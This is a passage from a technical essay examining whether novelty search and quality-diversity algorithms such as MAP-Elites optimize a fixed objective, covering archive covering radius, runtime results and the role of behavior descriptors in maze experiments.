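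Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that a large archive can usefully send the search back to places it has already visited, although researchers often say that the archive prevents this. In their toy problem, all behaviors lie on a spiral with 15 turns. They varied whether mutations were even or tended to push candidates outwards, and whether the search measured distance along the spiral or straight across it. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times without an archive. Only the combination of even mutations and distance along the spiral covered the whole space. In each of the other three, the 20 runs together left parts of the spiral unexplored.

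They then added an archive to the version with both biases. When the archive had no size limit, the search covered the spiral. The population moved outwards until the outer turns were crowded with archived behaviors, then back towards the center, then outwards again, in shrinking swings. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to make the population return fully, and the search succeeded reliably only with more than 1,000 entries.

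The example with 4 and −2 shows the same effect on a small scale. The search goes right, fills that side, and then goes left because the left is now more novel than the right. The search can backtrack like this without any score rising, because it returns to an old region when scores elsewhere have fallen further. In the ant maze, by contrast, the novelty scores of old behaviors did rise, which suggests that the search had lost track of them.

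### After the search has been everywhere

If the behavior space is bounded, the search eventually runs out of unvisited places. To study what happens next, Doncieux and colleagues ran two versions of novelty search for 1,000 generations on their toy problem, on the hard maze, and on a simulated arm that pushes a ball. They compared these versions with three other kinds of selection: by fitness, at random, and by distance beyond the area already explored. They ran each version 100 times on the toy problem and 20 times on each of the others.

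They studied evolvability, which they define as the ability to produce varied offspring through mutation. To measure it in the maze and arm problems, they generated 5,000 extra offspring from each genome and kept them out of the search. They recorded what share of a 2,500-cell grid these offspring reached and how evenly the offspring were spread over those cells.

Evolvability rose under novelty search and stayed high long after the population could reach the whole accessible space. The population also kept moving, and candidates were younger and behaved less like their parents than under the other kinds of selection. Under fitness selection, candidates stopped moving once they had found the goal. Rewarding distance beyond the explored area sometimes raised evolvability at first, but evolvability fell after candidates reached the edges, because those whose offspring stayed there did best.

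Doncieux and colleagues explain how a shifting novelty score favors genomes whose mutations change behavior a lot, even though the score doesn't measure this ability. A robot survives by reaching a behavior that is novel now, while its parent survived by reaching one that was novel a little earlier, and the two are usually far apart. Lineages that can make such jumps therefore last longer.

They tested the explanation by stopping the score from changing. After a number of generations, they saved the reference set, replaced the population with random robots, and scored candidates only against the saved set. In a control, they restarted the population the same way but let the reference set keep changing. Evolvability dropped sharply in both conditions, then recovered quickly in the control but stayed low with the saved set.

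This is the most direct evidence that the shifting of the novelty score matters. With a frozen reference set, the score is a fixed ranking of behaviors, and maximizing it no longer has the same effect. However, the frozen score ignored both new archive entries and the current population, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Ignoring the population meant that nothing discouraged robots from crowding into the same spot.

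*PATHFINDER* (2026) similarly compares two versions of a method for choosing which measurements to take next. One version computes novelty against a full set of points collected beforehand, and the other only against points measured so far. The second version kept making large jumps for longer, because each measurement made its surroundings less novel.

Two earlier studies found the opposite, with novelty search producing less evolvable candidates than selection for fitness did. One used two-legged walkers and the other used mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that behaviors in these problems are too fragile for a lineage to jump from one novel area to another, and that larger populations might have helped.

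### Can any process be said to have an objective?

One objection to treating the novelty score as a fixed function of behavior and archive is that someone could describe any process as having the objective of doing exactly what it does. *Defining optimization*, an undated web page on the theory of agents, compares this to the fact that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. It describes the problem as no serious threat to definitions of optimization, but says a good definition should deal with it.

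The objection is especially hard to answer here because the archive keeps growing. Suppose a program picks survivors by flipping coins and stores every winner. It might choose −2 over 4 at one step and 4 over −2 at the next. These choices look inconsistent, but the archive was different each time, so some function of behavior and archive fits both. If the archive is never the same twice, no two choices can contradict each other, so the existence of such a function isn't enough to show that the program is optimizing.

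The novelty score has a stronger claim to be an objective than a rule for following one particular trajectory. The experimenter writes the novelty rule down before the run, and the program uses it to pick the survivors. The rule is also short, taking one line plus a descriptor, while a trajectory objective for the maze runs by Doncieux and colleagues would have to list 100 survivors for each of 1,000 generations. We can also use the novelty rule to predict choices before the program makes them. If the archive holds −2, 0, 1 and 4, a candidate at 2.5 scores 1.5 and must beat one at −1, which scores 1. If −1 won, we would know that the program was not following the rule. The trajectory objective allows no such prediction, because nobody can write it down until the run is over.

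This shows that each round of selection maximizes a real objective, but not that the run as a whole optimizes anything. A program could use a formula to scramble each behavior together with the archive into a random-looking number, then keep the candidates with the highest numbers. This rule could also be short, stated beforehand and predictive. But every new archive entry would reshuffle all the scores, so a candidate's high score at one step would not help predict its score at the next, and the search would probably do no better than random selection.

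The novelty score changes much more gradually. When 4 enters the archive in the example, scores fall only for behaviors above 2.5, which are closer to 4 than to 1. A region that is novel in one generation is usually still fairly novel in the next, so the offspring of the first robots to reach it can survive and explore further.

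## Does the archive as a whole have a fixed objective?

A ranking of whole archives might stay fixed during a run, even though the ranking of single behaviors has to change as the archive grows. At any point in the run, an archive with robots all over the maze floor is arguably better than one that leaves half the floor empty. If novelty search works towards better archives in some such sense, it has a fixed objective, though one that ranks whole archives rather than the single behaviors Lehman and Stanley had in mind.

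*The Objective of Simple Novelty Search* (Wiegand, 2020) argues that the archive as a whole does have a fixed objective. Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (2020) extends the argument to versions of novelty search closer to the ones people use.

### Searching a space of archives

In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, each candidate is a possible solution. Wiegand argues that in novelty search the possible solutions are archives, and a new robot is only a possible addition to one. The search seems to diverge if we look at one robot at a time, because it keeps producing robots unlike the earlier ones. For the archive as a whole, its objectives are to cover the space as fully as possible and to keep the entries far apart so that few are wasted.

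Wiegand takes exact versions of these aims from the theory of nearest-neighbor methods:

- A set is an ε-cover of a space if every point of the space is less than ε away from some member of the set.
- A set is an ε-packing if any two of its members are more than 2ε apart.
- A set is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, so that every point has a member within ε and the members are more than ε apart.

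Suppose a corridor is 10 units long and the archive holds robots that stopped at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Every point in the corridor is within 1 unit of a robot, and neighboring robots are 2 units apart, so the archive is an ε-net for ε = 1.5. If the robot at 5 were removed, the archive would no longer be a cover, because the nearest robots to that point would be 2 units away. Adding a robot at 5.1 instead would leave the archive a cover but not a net, because that robot would be only 0.1 units from the one at 5.

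Lehman and Stanley's original archive rule leads to such a net under simple conditions. If $k = 1$, a behavior enters the archive only if it is more than $\rho_{min}$ from every existing entry, so the entries stay more than $\rho_{min}$ apart and only a limited number can fit in a bounded space. If the search continues until nothing more can enter, every point of the space lies within $\rho_{min}$ of an entry. Apart from ties, the archive is then an ε-net with ε = $\rho_{min}$. Many archives qualify, so the target is a set of archives.

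This reasoning fails for larger $k$. With $k = 3$ and a threshold of 0.45, a behavior whose nearest entries are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.7 away scores 0.47 and enters the archive, although it is almost a copy of an existing entry.

### Wiegand's experiments

Wiegand's first paper used a simplified novelty search that had no separate population and drew its parents at random from the archive. It concluded that the archive moves towards better covers and better packings, and that the search can converge even in an unbounded space. The second paper restored the separate population. Each genome is five unbounded numbers, and mutation changes each number by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. In each generation, the parents produce a larger number of children. Children whose novelty score against the archive is above 0.45 (with $k = 3$) join it, and the children most novel relative to their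 siblings become the next parents.

Wiegand tested seven combinations of parent and child numbers, from 2 parents with 8 children to 16 parents with 32 children, and a control without a population. Each had 50 trials of 500 generations. Wiegand took the search to be converging when an estimate of packing overtook an estimate of cover. This happened in all seven combinations but not in the control, and Wiegand concluded that a population can even speed up convergence.

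The experiment measures distances between genomes instead of behaviors. Wiegand considers this harmless because the question is only whether an objective exists. But it makes the search easier, because a small mutation can always reach any nearby point. In a maze, a robot may need a very different network to stop on the other side of a wall.

The estimate of packing is a bigger problem. Wiegand uses half the largest distance between any two entries, as in the first paper, but the definition uses the smallest distance. Adding an entry can never raise the smallest distance or lower the largest. Half the largest distance measures how wide the archive is. Wiegand takes a rising estimate with flat cover to mean that the search is adding points inside the region it already surrounds. But points inside that region can't raise the largest distance, so a rising estimate means that the archive is still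 getting wider.

The cover values are also hard to reconcile with the method. To estimate cover, Wiegand samples points from a box that extends 50 units (0.1 × 500) in each direction from the center and takes the largest distance from any of them to the nearest archive entry. In the plot for 2 parents and 8 children, the axis labels stop at 1.25. A five-dimensional ball with that radius has a volume of about 16, while the box has a volume of 10 billion. The archive gained at most 4,000 entries in 500 generations of 8 children, so at most about 0.0006% of the box lies within 1.25 of an entry. Practically every sampled point should be farther than that from the nearest entry, so the plotted values must come from a much smaller region or from distances on another scale.

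The control is slower because it produces only one child per generation, or 500 in a full trial, while the other versions produce between 4,000 and 16,000. That difference has little to do with populations. Also, no version used random selection, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from selecting for novelty.

Wiegand's later journal article, *Preliminary Analysis of Simple Novelty Search* (2023), describes the archive in its abstract as driven by two "measures", which the conference paper called "objectives". Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, say the article shows that novelty search converges in the space of archives. The conference experiment only weakly supports that claim, but there is a better argument for a version of it.

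### An ideal novelty search covers a bounded space almost as well as possible

Suppose a novelty search has a bounded behavior space and $k = 1$, compares behaviors only with the archive, and never deletes an entry. If each round finds the most novel behavior in the entire space and adds it to the archive, the procedure is farthest-first traversal, which computer scientists use to pick well-spread cluster centers for data.

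An archive $A$ in a behavior space $B$ has the covering radius

$$R(A) = \max_{b \in B}\, \min_{a \in A}\, \mathrm{dist}(b, a)$$

In the maze, the covering radius is the largest distance from any point on the floor to the nearest archived robot. An archive with a smaller radius ranks higher, and this ranking stays the same throughout the run. When $k = 1$, the covering radius is also the highest novelty score still available, so the ideal search always adds its next entry at the point farthest from its nearest archived robot.

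After $n$ entries, the covering radius of this archive is at most twice the smallest that any $n$ points could achieve. The proof is short:

1. Let $r$ be the covering radius after $n$ entries, and let $p$ be a point at distance $r$ from its nearest entry.
2. When the search added an entry, that entry's distance to all earlier ones was at least the covering radius at the time. New entries can't increase the covering radius, so this distance was at least $r$. The $n$ entries and $p$ are therefore $n + 1$ points, any two of which are at least $r$ apart.
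3. Now take the best possible set of $n$ points, with covering radius $r^*$. Each of the $n + 1$ points is within $r^*$ of some member of this set. There are more points than members, so two of the points must share a member, and they are at most $2r^*$ apart.
4. The same two points are at least $r$ apart, so $r \le 2r^*$.

If behaviors are numbers from 0 to 1 and the archive starts with 0, the search proceeds like this:

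| Entries | Archive | Covering radius | Best possible radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1.25 |

The guarantee holds at every stage, even though the search doesn't know how many entries it will eventually make.

In the earlier example, the search chose 4 over −2 and then −2 over 4, but both choices improve the archive by the same fixed measure, its covering radius. If behaviors can lie between −2 and 4, the archive {0, 1} has a covering radius of 3. Adding 4 lowers it to 2, and then adding −2 lowers it to 1.5.

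The ideal search is a greedy procedure with a guarantee about the whole run, but it does not always choose the addition that lowers the covering radius most. Starting from 0 alone, for example, it adds 1, which gives a radius of 1/2, although adding 2/3 would have given 1/3.

### Why real searches lack the guarantee

A real novelty search can't examine the whole behavior space. It chooses from a few hundred robots, most of them mutants of robots it already has. Part of the proof still applies. If every new entry is at least $1/c$ times as novel as the most novel behavior in the space, the same steps show that the covering radius is at most $2c$ times the best possible. For example, if every new entry is at least half as novel as the most novel behavior, the covering radius is at most 4 times the best possible.

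But nothing guarantees any particular $c$. All the current robots may be in the first room, while an undiscovered room lies 100 units away. If their mutants stop at most 1 unit from an existing entry, the search keeps adding robots to the first room, and the covering radius stays at about 100. Other common choices also invalidate the proof. Averaging over 15 neighbors or archiving offspring at random can leave entries very close together, and a size limit forces the search to delete entries, which can increase the covering radius.

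Showing that the covering radius never rises is also not enough, because that is true of any archive that only grows, even one filled at random. Selection for novelty has to improve the archive faster than chance does, and the evidence for that is mixed. Novelty search easily beat random selection on Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, but they counted runs that reached the goal, not archive coverage. In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, random sampling covered more cells than novelty search with local competition.

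A set of constant size is a cleaner test because it can't improve merely by growing. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* used novelty search to spread out a set of 100 text prompts. Over 2,000 iterations, a measure of how far each prompt is from its nearest neighbors rose steadily from 0.63 to 0.75. The search therefore improved the set as a whole, at least by a measure closely related to the novelty score.

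### MAP-Elites climbs the QD-score

The case for a fixed objective is much simpler for MAP-Elites. Suppose that fitness is never negative and that the simulator measures it without noise. When an offspring $y$ with fitness $f(y)$ lands in cell $i$, only three things can happen to the QD-score:

- If the cell is empty, the score rises by $f(y)$.
- If the cell's occupant has a lower fitness $Q_i$, the offspring replaces it and the score rises by $f(y) - Q_i$.
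- Otherwise the algorithm discards the offspring and the score stays the same.

So the QD-score never falls. If all fitness values are positive, an offspring enters the grid exactly when it would raise the score. MAP-Elites then accepts and rejects exactly the same offspring as a standard hill climber that treats whole grids as candidate solutions, considers one change at a time, and accepts a change only if it raises the QD-score.

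When fitness measurements are noisy, the true QD-score can fall. An offspring whose true fitness is 650 might be measured at 720 and replace an occupant whose true and recorded fitness are both 700. The recorded QD-score then rises by 20 while the true one falls by 50.

Like the QD-score, the number of filled cells, the best fitness in the grid and the sum of the squared fitness values never fall. MAP-Elites follows a cell-by-cell comparison, in which one grid beats another if it is at least as good in every cell and better in at least one. This leaves many grids unranked. For example, a grid with fitness values of 750 and 100 neither beats nor loses to one with values of 400 and 600, although the second has the higher QD-score. All these measures reach their maximum when every cell that can be filled holds its best possible candidate. MAP-Elites therefore has a fixed target, even though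 its rule gives no way to weigh a gain in one cell against a loss in another.

The answer depends on whether the archive has a grid. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor et al., 2025) recasts quality-diversity search as an ordinary genetic algorithm that changes the fitness values instead of sorting candidates into cells. A candidate's score is its average distance in behavior space to the $k$ nearest fitter candidates. The fittest candidate gets an infinite score, and a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates survive. A candidate can therefore survive by being very fit or by being far from anything fitter.

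Suppose there is room for two survivors and $k = 1$. One candidate has behavior 0 and fitness 10, and another has behavior 1 and fitness 9. A third arrives with behavior 5 and fitness 1. The first survives because no candidate is fitter. The second is 1 away from a fitter candidate and the third is 4 away, so the third replaces the second. The total fitness falls from 19 to 11, and so does the QD-score on a grid with cells 1 unit wide. The argument for MAP-Elites therefore doesn't carry over, although the survivors are more spread out.

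### How quickly MAP-Elites improves its grid

A score that never falls can still take extremely long to reach its maximum. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied a simple version of MAP-Elites in which genomes are strings of $n$ bits and a string's cell is the number of ones in it. There are $n + 1$ cells, and flipping one bit of a string always moves it to a neighboring cell. They proved that the expected time to fill every cell is at most on the order of $n^2 \log n$ evaluations, whatever the fitness function.

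Filling every cell with its best possible string can take exponential time, because the cell for strings with half ones contains an enormous number of strings and the fitness function might not indicate which one is best. MAP-Elites never lowers the QD-score, but the only general guarantee of speed is for coverage, and it applies only to cells like these.

Selecting for fitness can even slow coverage down. Suppose that $n = 5$ and the grid has three cells, which hold strings with zero or one 1s, two or three 1s, and four or five 1s. If fitness is the number of 1s, the middle cell will usually end up with a string that has three. A mutation must then remove at least two 1s at once to reach the first cell, while removing one would be enough from a string with two. Bossek and Sudholt proved that on this fitness function the time to fill the grid grows exponentially with the width of the cells,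 except in the trivial case of a single cell.

Qian and colleagues ask whether keeping a diverse grid helps to find a single good solution. They compare MAP-Elites with an algorithm that has the same population size and the same mutations but lets every offspring compete with the worst member of the entire population. One of their problems is to choose at most $r$ items from a collection so that a function $f$ of the chosen set is as large as possible. Adding items never lowers $f$, and the function is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. For any set $X$ contained in a larger set $Y$, and any item $v$ outside $Y$,

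$$f(X \cup \{v\}) - f(X) \ge f(Y \cup \{v\}) - f(Y)$$

MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of items. Once it has found the empty set, it can build a good solution one item at a time, moving from cell to cell. At each step, adding some single item closes at least $1/r$ of the remaining gap to the best possible value, OPT. After $j$ such steps, the cell for $j$ items holds a set worth at least $(1 - (1 - 1/r)^j)$ of OPT. With $r = 3$, that is 33%, then 56%, then 70%. For any $r$, the last step reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, and the expected time is on the order of $n^2(\log n + r)$ for a collection of $n$ items. Bossek and Sudholt had proved the same guarantee for their version. The local replacement rule matters here because it prevents a more valuable set of three items from replacing a set of two.

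The comparison algorithm needs exponential expected time on one such problem to do better than about half of OPT. The proof relies on an extremely unlikely start in which the whole population fills up with copies of one mediocre solution or with others just as good. Escaping takes so long that this rare case alone makes the average exponential, so the result doesn't mean that the algorithm usually fails.

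Qian and colleagues prove a similar contrast for the problem of covering $m$ elements with a collection of sets of the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of $\ln m + 1$ of that minimum in polynomial expected time. Bossek and Sudholt show that it also finds the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They divide networks into cells by the number of disconnected pieces, and the search can move from each cell to the next by adding the link of lowest weight that joins two pieces. This process starts from the empty network. The conference version of their paper had a flawed proof of how quickly the search finds that network, and they replaced the bound with a somewhat weaker one.

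These are strong results about MAP-Elites as an optimizer of single candidates, not of the whole archive. In the submodularity proofs, diminishing returns are a property of the fitness function, not of the archive's score. Qian and colleagues leave the analysis of the QD-score to future work. In each problem, the cells also conveniently match the steps of a good solution.

### Uniform sampling as a possible end state

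Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx expect novelty search to sample uniformly in the long run, which would be a different end state. Qian and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the search has a fixed target in a bounded space, which is that over a long period equal numbers of robots stop in equal areas of the floor. This is compatible with the later observation by Doncieux and colleagues that the population never settles down.

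*Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues, 2024) reformulates novelty search in a way that suggests a similar answer. Its method estimates how densely the search has filled each part of the behavior space, then moves towards parts with low density. The kernel density estimate it uses places a small hump on each known behavior and adds the humps together. The paper proves that novelty search is a special case of this method. Like the novelty score, the density estimate changes with every new behavior, but always adding where the density is lowest should gradually make the density more even.

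Uniform density and a small covering radius are different targets. If we space 1,000 points evenly between 0 and 1, the covering radius can be as low as 0.0005. If we place them uniformly at random, some bunch together and leave gaps, so the covering radius is on average more than seven times larger. The ideal search from the proof always keeps the radius within twice the smallest possible. So if Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx are right about real novelty search, it covers the space noticeably less efficiently than the ideal version, although both would eventually reach every part of it.

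### What remains when the space is unbounded

In an unbounded space, some points are arbitrarily far from every robot in any finite archive. The covering radius is therefore infinite before and after every addition, so we can't use it to rank archives. The ideal search can't run either, because there is no farthest point to add.

Wiegand avoids this by measuring coverage within a box, but the box's size depends on the number of generations, so the standard is fixed only once the experimenter has decided when to stop. Extending a run from 500 to 1,000 generations would double the box's length in each of the five dimensions and multiply its volume by 32. An archive that covers the first box well may cover the second very badly.

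One can still measure an archive in an unbounded space by dividing the space into cells of equal size and counting how many the archive has reached. This count ranks archives the same way throughout the run and can't fall if the search never deletes an entry, but it has no maximum. Novelty search in an unbounded space can therefore have a fixed objective, in the broad sense of a ranking of outcomes, without a particular archive or set of archives to reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer walls of their maze, robots that kept stopping at new spots outside were improving the archive by this measure, even though most runs never solved the maze.

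Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, describe novelty search as sampling without any pre-ordained objective function. That is accurate if only something the user specifies beforehand counts as an objective, since users of novelty search don't have to write down a ranking of archives.

### Can a search pursue an objective that it never computes?

MAP-Elites doesn't need to compute the QD-score, and novelty search doesn't measure the covering radius of the whole space. One might object that observers apply these standards afterwards, and that the programs only compare candidates.

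For MAP-Elites, this objection isn't convincing. We could add a line of code that computes the QD-score and accepts an offspring only if the score rises. With positive, noiseless fitness, this line would never change which offspring the program accepts. The program would produce the same grids as before, so it would be odd to say that it has an objective for its grid only after the change.

A better test is whether the program's choices depend on how they would change the archive. A program that accepts candidates by coin flip fails this test. Its archive covers more and more of the space, but it would accept the same candidates even if they didn't improve coverage. MAP-Elites passes when it decides whether to store an offspring, but not when it chooses a parent, because it draws from all filled cells with equal probability, including those whose occupants have no prospect of producing anything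 useful.

The ideal novelty search also passes, since it always adds the point that the archive covers worst. A real novelty search passes only in part, because its choices depend on the gaps near its current mutants, and filling those gaps often doesn't reduce the covering radius of the whole space. The search can spend many generations spreading robots through the first room while the largest gap, in a room it hasn't discovered, stays the same size.

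## Does the choice of behavior descriptor fix the target in advance?

All these archive rankings depend on the behavior descriptor, which a person picked before the run in most experiments. Critics argue that this just moves the objective from the fitness function into the descriptor, because whoever picks the descriptor decides which differences between robots count.

Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) make a version of this charge in *Agent Spaces*. They treat novelty search as a family of methods, one for each way of turning agents into points in a behavior space. Because a person supplies that step, they argue, the exploration, the resulting diversity and the final reward all depend on that person's beliefs about the problem. They object in particular to Lehman and Stanley's advice that "like the fitness function, this measure must be fitted to the domain". Following that advice makes it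 very hard to tell whether a success came from the algorithm, the problem or the good judgment of the person who set up the search.

Raisbeck and colleagues don't claim that a descriptor is a reward in disguise. They define this kind of exploration as search that compares agents by something other than expected reward, and they count novelty search as a clear example. Their complaint is that the results are subjective. Whether the descriptor also fixes the target is a further question, and a critic could mean claims of very different strength by it:

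- The descriptor fixes the space that the search tries to cover.
- The descriptor makes some solutions likelier than others.
- The descriptor already contains the solution.

### What a descriptor leaves out

The claim about the space is true almost by definition, as long as a person chooses the descriptor and never changes it. Suppose that three robots have driven through the maze:

| Robot | Where it stops | Total distance traveled |
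|---|---|---|
| A | At the goal | 300 |
| B | In a dead end | 300 |
| C | In the same dead end | 120 |

If the descriptor is final position, B and C are identical and only A differs, whereas if it is total distance traveled, A and B are identical and only C differs. An archive of only B and C is poor by final position, because both robots are in the same place, but by total distance it is as good as an archive of A and C. A search that uses total distance could therefore fill its whole behavior space without storing a robot that solves the maze.

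Archives can be ranked only after someone has chosen a descriptor. But that choice doesn't settle everything about the space, because the designer often doesn't know in advance which values a robot can reach.

Lehman and Stanley chose final position as the descriptor because success in a maze depends on where the robot ends up, not how it gets there. They acknowledge that this choice biases the search, though in a different way than a fitness function does. The descriptor can take the goal as a value, so a robot that reaches the goal can count as novel, but the novelty score treats the goal like every other position on the floor. They could have used the same descriptor if the goal had been in another corner.

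A descriptor can contain the solution, for example if its value is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 when it doesn't. After the first few failures, success is the only novel behavior left. But this descriptor would be nearly useless, because until a robot happened to succeed, every robot would have a value of 0 and a novelty score of 0, and the search would select parents at random. The robot's final position works far better as a descriptor, although it doesn't single out any particular place.

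### A bias in the walking experiment

The descriptor for the two-legged robot, the position of its center of mass at each second, has a less obvious bias. It exaggerates differences between robots that end up far from the start. Lehman and Stanley squared each offset from the start, keeping its sign, because their fitness function also used squared distance and they wanted a fair comparison. Two robots 1 and 2 meters from the start along one axis therefore get the values 1 and 4, a gap of 3, while two robots at 4 and 5 meters get 16 and 25, a gap of 9. The novelty metric then squares these gaps, to 9 and 81.

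A difference of one meter therefore counts nine times as much between the two robots that walked farther. Lehman and Stanley describe the search as agnostic about what is good or bad, but with these numbers it favors robots that get far from the start, which is the task. They don't report a version without the squaring, so it is unclear how much this contributed to novelty search's longer walks.

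The distance function can change the order of candidates even when the descriptor stays the same. Raisbeck and colleagues point out that squared distance, which the maze experiments used, is not a mathematical metric. Suppose that $k = 2$, one robot's neighbors are 1 and 9 units away, and another's are both 6 units away. The second robot ranks higher with ordinary distances (6 to 5), but the first ranks higher with squared distances (41 to 36). So if the descriptor carries hidden preferences, the distance function does too.

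### How much the descriptor matters in a maze

Lehman and Stanley found that many changes to the descriptor make hardly any difference on the hard maze. This is evidence that the descriptor doesn't contain the solution, since changing it should then make a large difference. They first lengthened the descriptor by recording the robot's position at several moments instead of only at the end. With 200 recorded positions, the behavior space has 400 dimensions, and two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as different. Novelty search still found the goal consistently, with no significant loss of performance over 40 runs.

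They then made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two by two squares up to about 16.8 million by 16.8 million, and ran the search 40 times on each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 robot trials, twice the limit in the original experiment. The search became noticeably slower only on the two coarsest grids. It was slowest on the four-by-four grid, averaging 117,107 trials, about three times as many as with exact positions.

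The two-by-two grid is hard to reconcile with the claim that the descriptor contains the solution. The grid has only four values, so a robot at the goal gets the same value as a robot anywhere else in that quarter of the maze. The descriptor presumably helps the search reach each quarter, but finding the goal within a quarter is left to mutation.

Which robots the descriptor treats as the same matters more than how much detail it records. Lehman and Stanley conclude that grouping robots together does harm when it hides stepping stones. A coarse grid groups only robots that are close to one another, while the much less successful descriptor based on fitness also groups robots that are far apart.

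Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tried to specify when it helps for a descriptor to give different genomes the same value. They define a genome's potential by the fitness its descendants are likely to have after a given number of mutations. In their view, a good descriptor gives two genomes the same value if their potential is similar and different values if it is not.

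They tested this on a 100-by-100 grid. Each genome held four points, all starting in the corner (0, 0), and the task was to move one particular point to the opposite corner, (99, 99). The other three points had no effect on success. They ran each version 70 times, with up to 2 million evaluations per run. The search failed in 29 runs when the descriptor included all four points and in 21 when it included three. When the descriptor included only the relevant point, the search needed an average of 63,440 evaluations.

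Next they folded the grid in half along the diagonal that joins the start to the goal, so that points such as (10, 60) and (60, 10) had the same descriptor value. Points that match under this fold are equally far from the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced a behavior space of the same size, but only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded. That fold gives the start and the goal the same descriptor value, so once a point has crossed the middle of the grid, further progress towards the goal brings it back to descriptor values the search has already covered.

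This is strong evidence that the descriptor influences which solutions appear. Both folds discard the same amount of detail, and only someone who knows where the goal is can tell which one will help.

Kistemaker and Whiteson also laid coarser grids over the original one. Grouping neighboring points never sped up the search, and it hurt performance once the squares were too large for a mutation to cross easily. With mutations of up to 3 units, performance dropped when the squares grew from 2 to 5 units wide. All points inside a large square count as the same, so the search there becomes random. This may also be why only the coarsest grids slowed the search in the hard maze.

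Results were less predictable in real mazes. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared final position with a descriptor that recorded the robot's position at eight moments, again with 70 runs each. The two did about equally well on the hard maze, and final position did better on the medium maze. On a third, star-shaped maze, final position did substantially worse, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors and ended up in nearly the same place, although some had more promising routes than others.

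They call it ironic that novelty search is meant to work independently of fitness but needs prior knowledge closely tied to it. They suggest that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult in general as solving the original problem. But they distinguish a descriptor from a carefully shaped fitness function. To choose a descriptor, the designer has to know which features affect fitness, but not how. In the maze, the designer has to know that location matters, but not which locations lead to the goal.

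### Descriptors aligned with quality

Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) showed in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* that how well quality-diversity algorithms perform depends on how well the descriptor is aligned with the measure of quality. A descriptor is aligned if finding new behaviors tends to lead to higher quality. In a maze, final position is highly aligned, because a search that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually find the goal. The number of legs on a simulated creature is not highly aligned with walking ability, because changing the number doesn't by itself improve walking.

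The follow-up paper, *Quality Diversity*, tested this on harder mazes with two descriptors. The first was the robot's final position. The second recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each fifth of its trial, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible behaviors. A robot can produce any of these without reaching the goal.

The experiment compared 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor, including an ordinary fitness-based search, with 20 runs of each combination on each of three mazes, for a total of 900 runs. The two larger mazes each had four separate routes to the goal and several dead ends. The QD-score always used facing direction, whichever descriptor guided the search, on the assumption that the user wanted robots with varied facing directions.

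| Maze | Progress towards the goal | Quality-diversity algorithms with the higher QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Every method found solutions | Those using direction |
| Larger, with routes of unequal difficulty | Position beat fitness, and direction did worse than fitness | About equal |
| Larger, with equally hard routes | Position beat fitness, and direction did worse than fitness | Those using position |

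Seeking novelty in facing direction was worse at solving the larger mazes than selecting for fitness. On the hardest maze, only one of the methods that used direction alone found any solutions, and it found two in its 20 runs. Ignoring the objective helps only if the search instead rewards a suitable kind of difference in behavior.

On the hardest maze, the search designed to collect good robots for every pattern of facing directions surprisingly produced a worse collection, as measured by QD-score, than the search that varied final position without regard to direction. An objective for a whole archive can therefore be deceptive, just as distance to the goal is deceptive for a single robot. The designer may fix the space that the archive should cover, but targeting that space directly is not always the best way to cover it.

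One method used both descriptors, selecting for novelty in final position, novelty in facing direction, and fitness relative to robots with similar facing directions. It was among the best methods on all three mazes.

*Quality Diversity* gives two signs of an aligned descriptor. Each behavior should correspond to only a narrow range of fitness values, and neighboring behaviors should have similar maximum fitness. These signs can't be sufficient, because fitness used as the descriptor shows both perfectly, yet it did poorly on the hard maze. The paper also suggests testing a descriptor by checking whether novelty search with it beats a search for fitness. A researcher who keeps only descriptors that pass this test is choosing them by how well they serve the objective, even though the objective isn't part of the novelty score.

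### General descriptors and learned ones

One response to the charge is to stop fitting descriptors to the task. Some researchers have used everything the agent observes, or a video game's entire memory, as the descriptor. Raisbeck and colleagues discuss a descriptor that lists what an agent would do in each of a chosen set of situations. With a suitable set, it contains all the information that any other description of the agent's behavior could use. But somebody still has to choose the situations and how much to weight each one. If the list includes every situation, two agents can count as different because of how they would act in situations neither ever encounters.

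Their own solution is to compare agents by what they do in the situations an agent actually meets. Two agents count as the same if they have no chance of meeting a situation in which they would act differently. This requires no knowledge of the particular task, but each agent gets its own measure of distance. It also loses much of what makes final position useful. Two maze robots that reach the same corner with slightly different turns count as different agents, although the difference may not matter for anything the user wants.

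Another response is to let a program learn the descriptor. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) presents AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm in which an encoder compresses a robot's raw sensor data into a few numbers and uses these as the descriptor. The algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. It selects parents from the archive, produces offspring, records their fitness and sensor data, and uses the encoder to decide where they belong.
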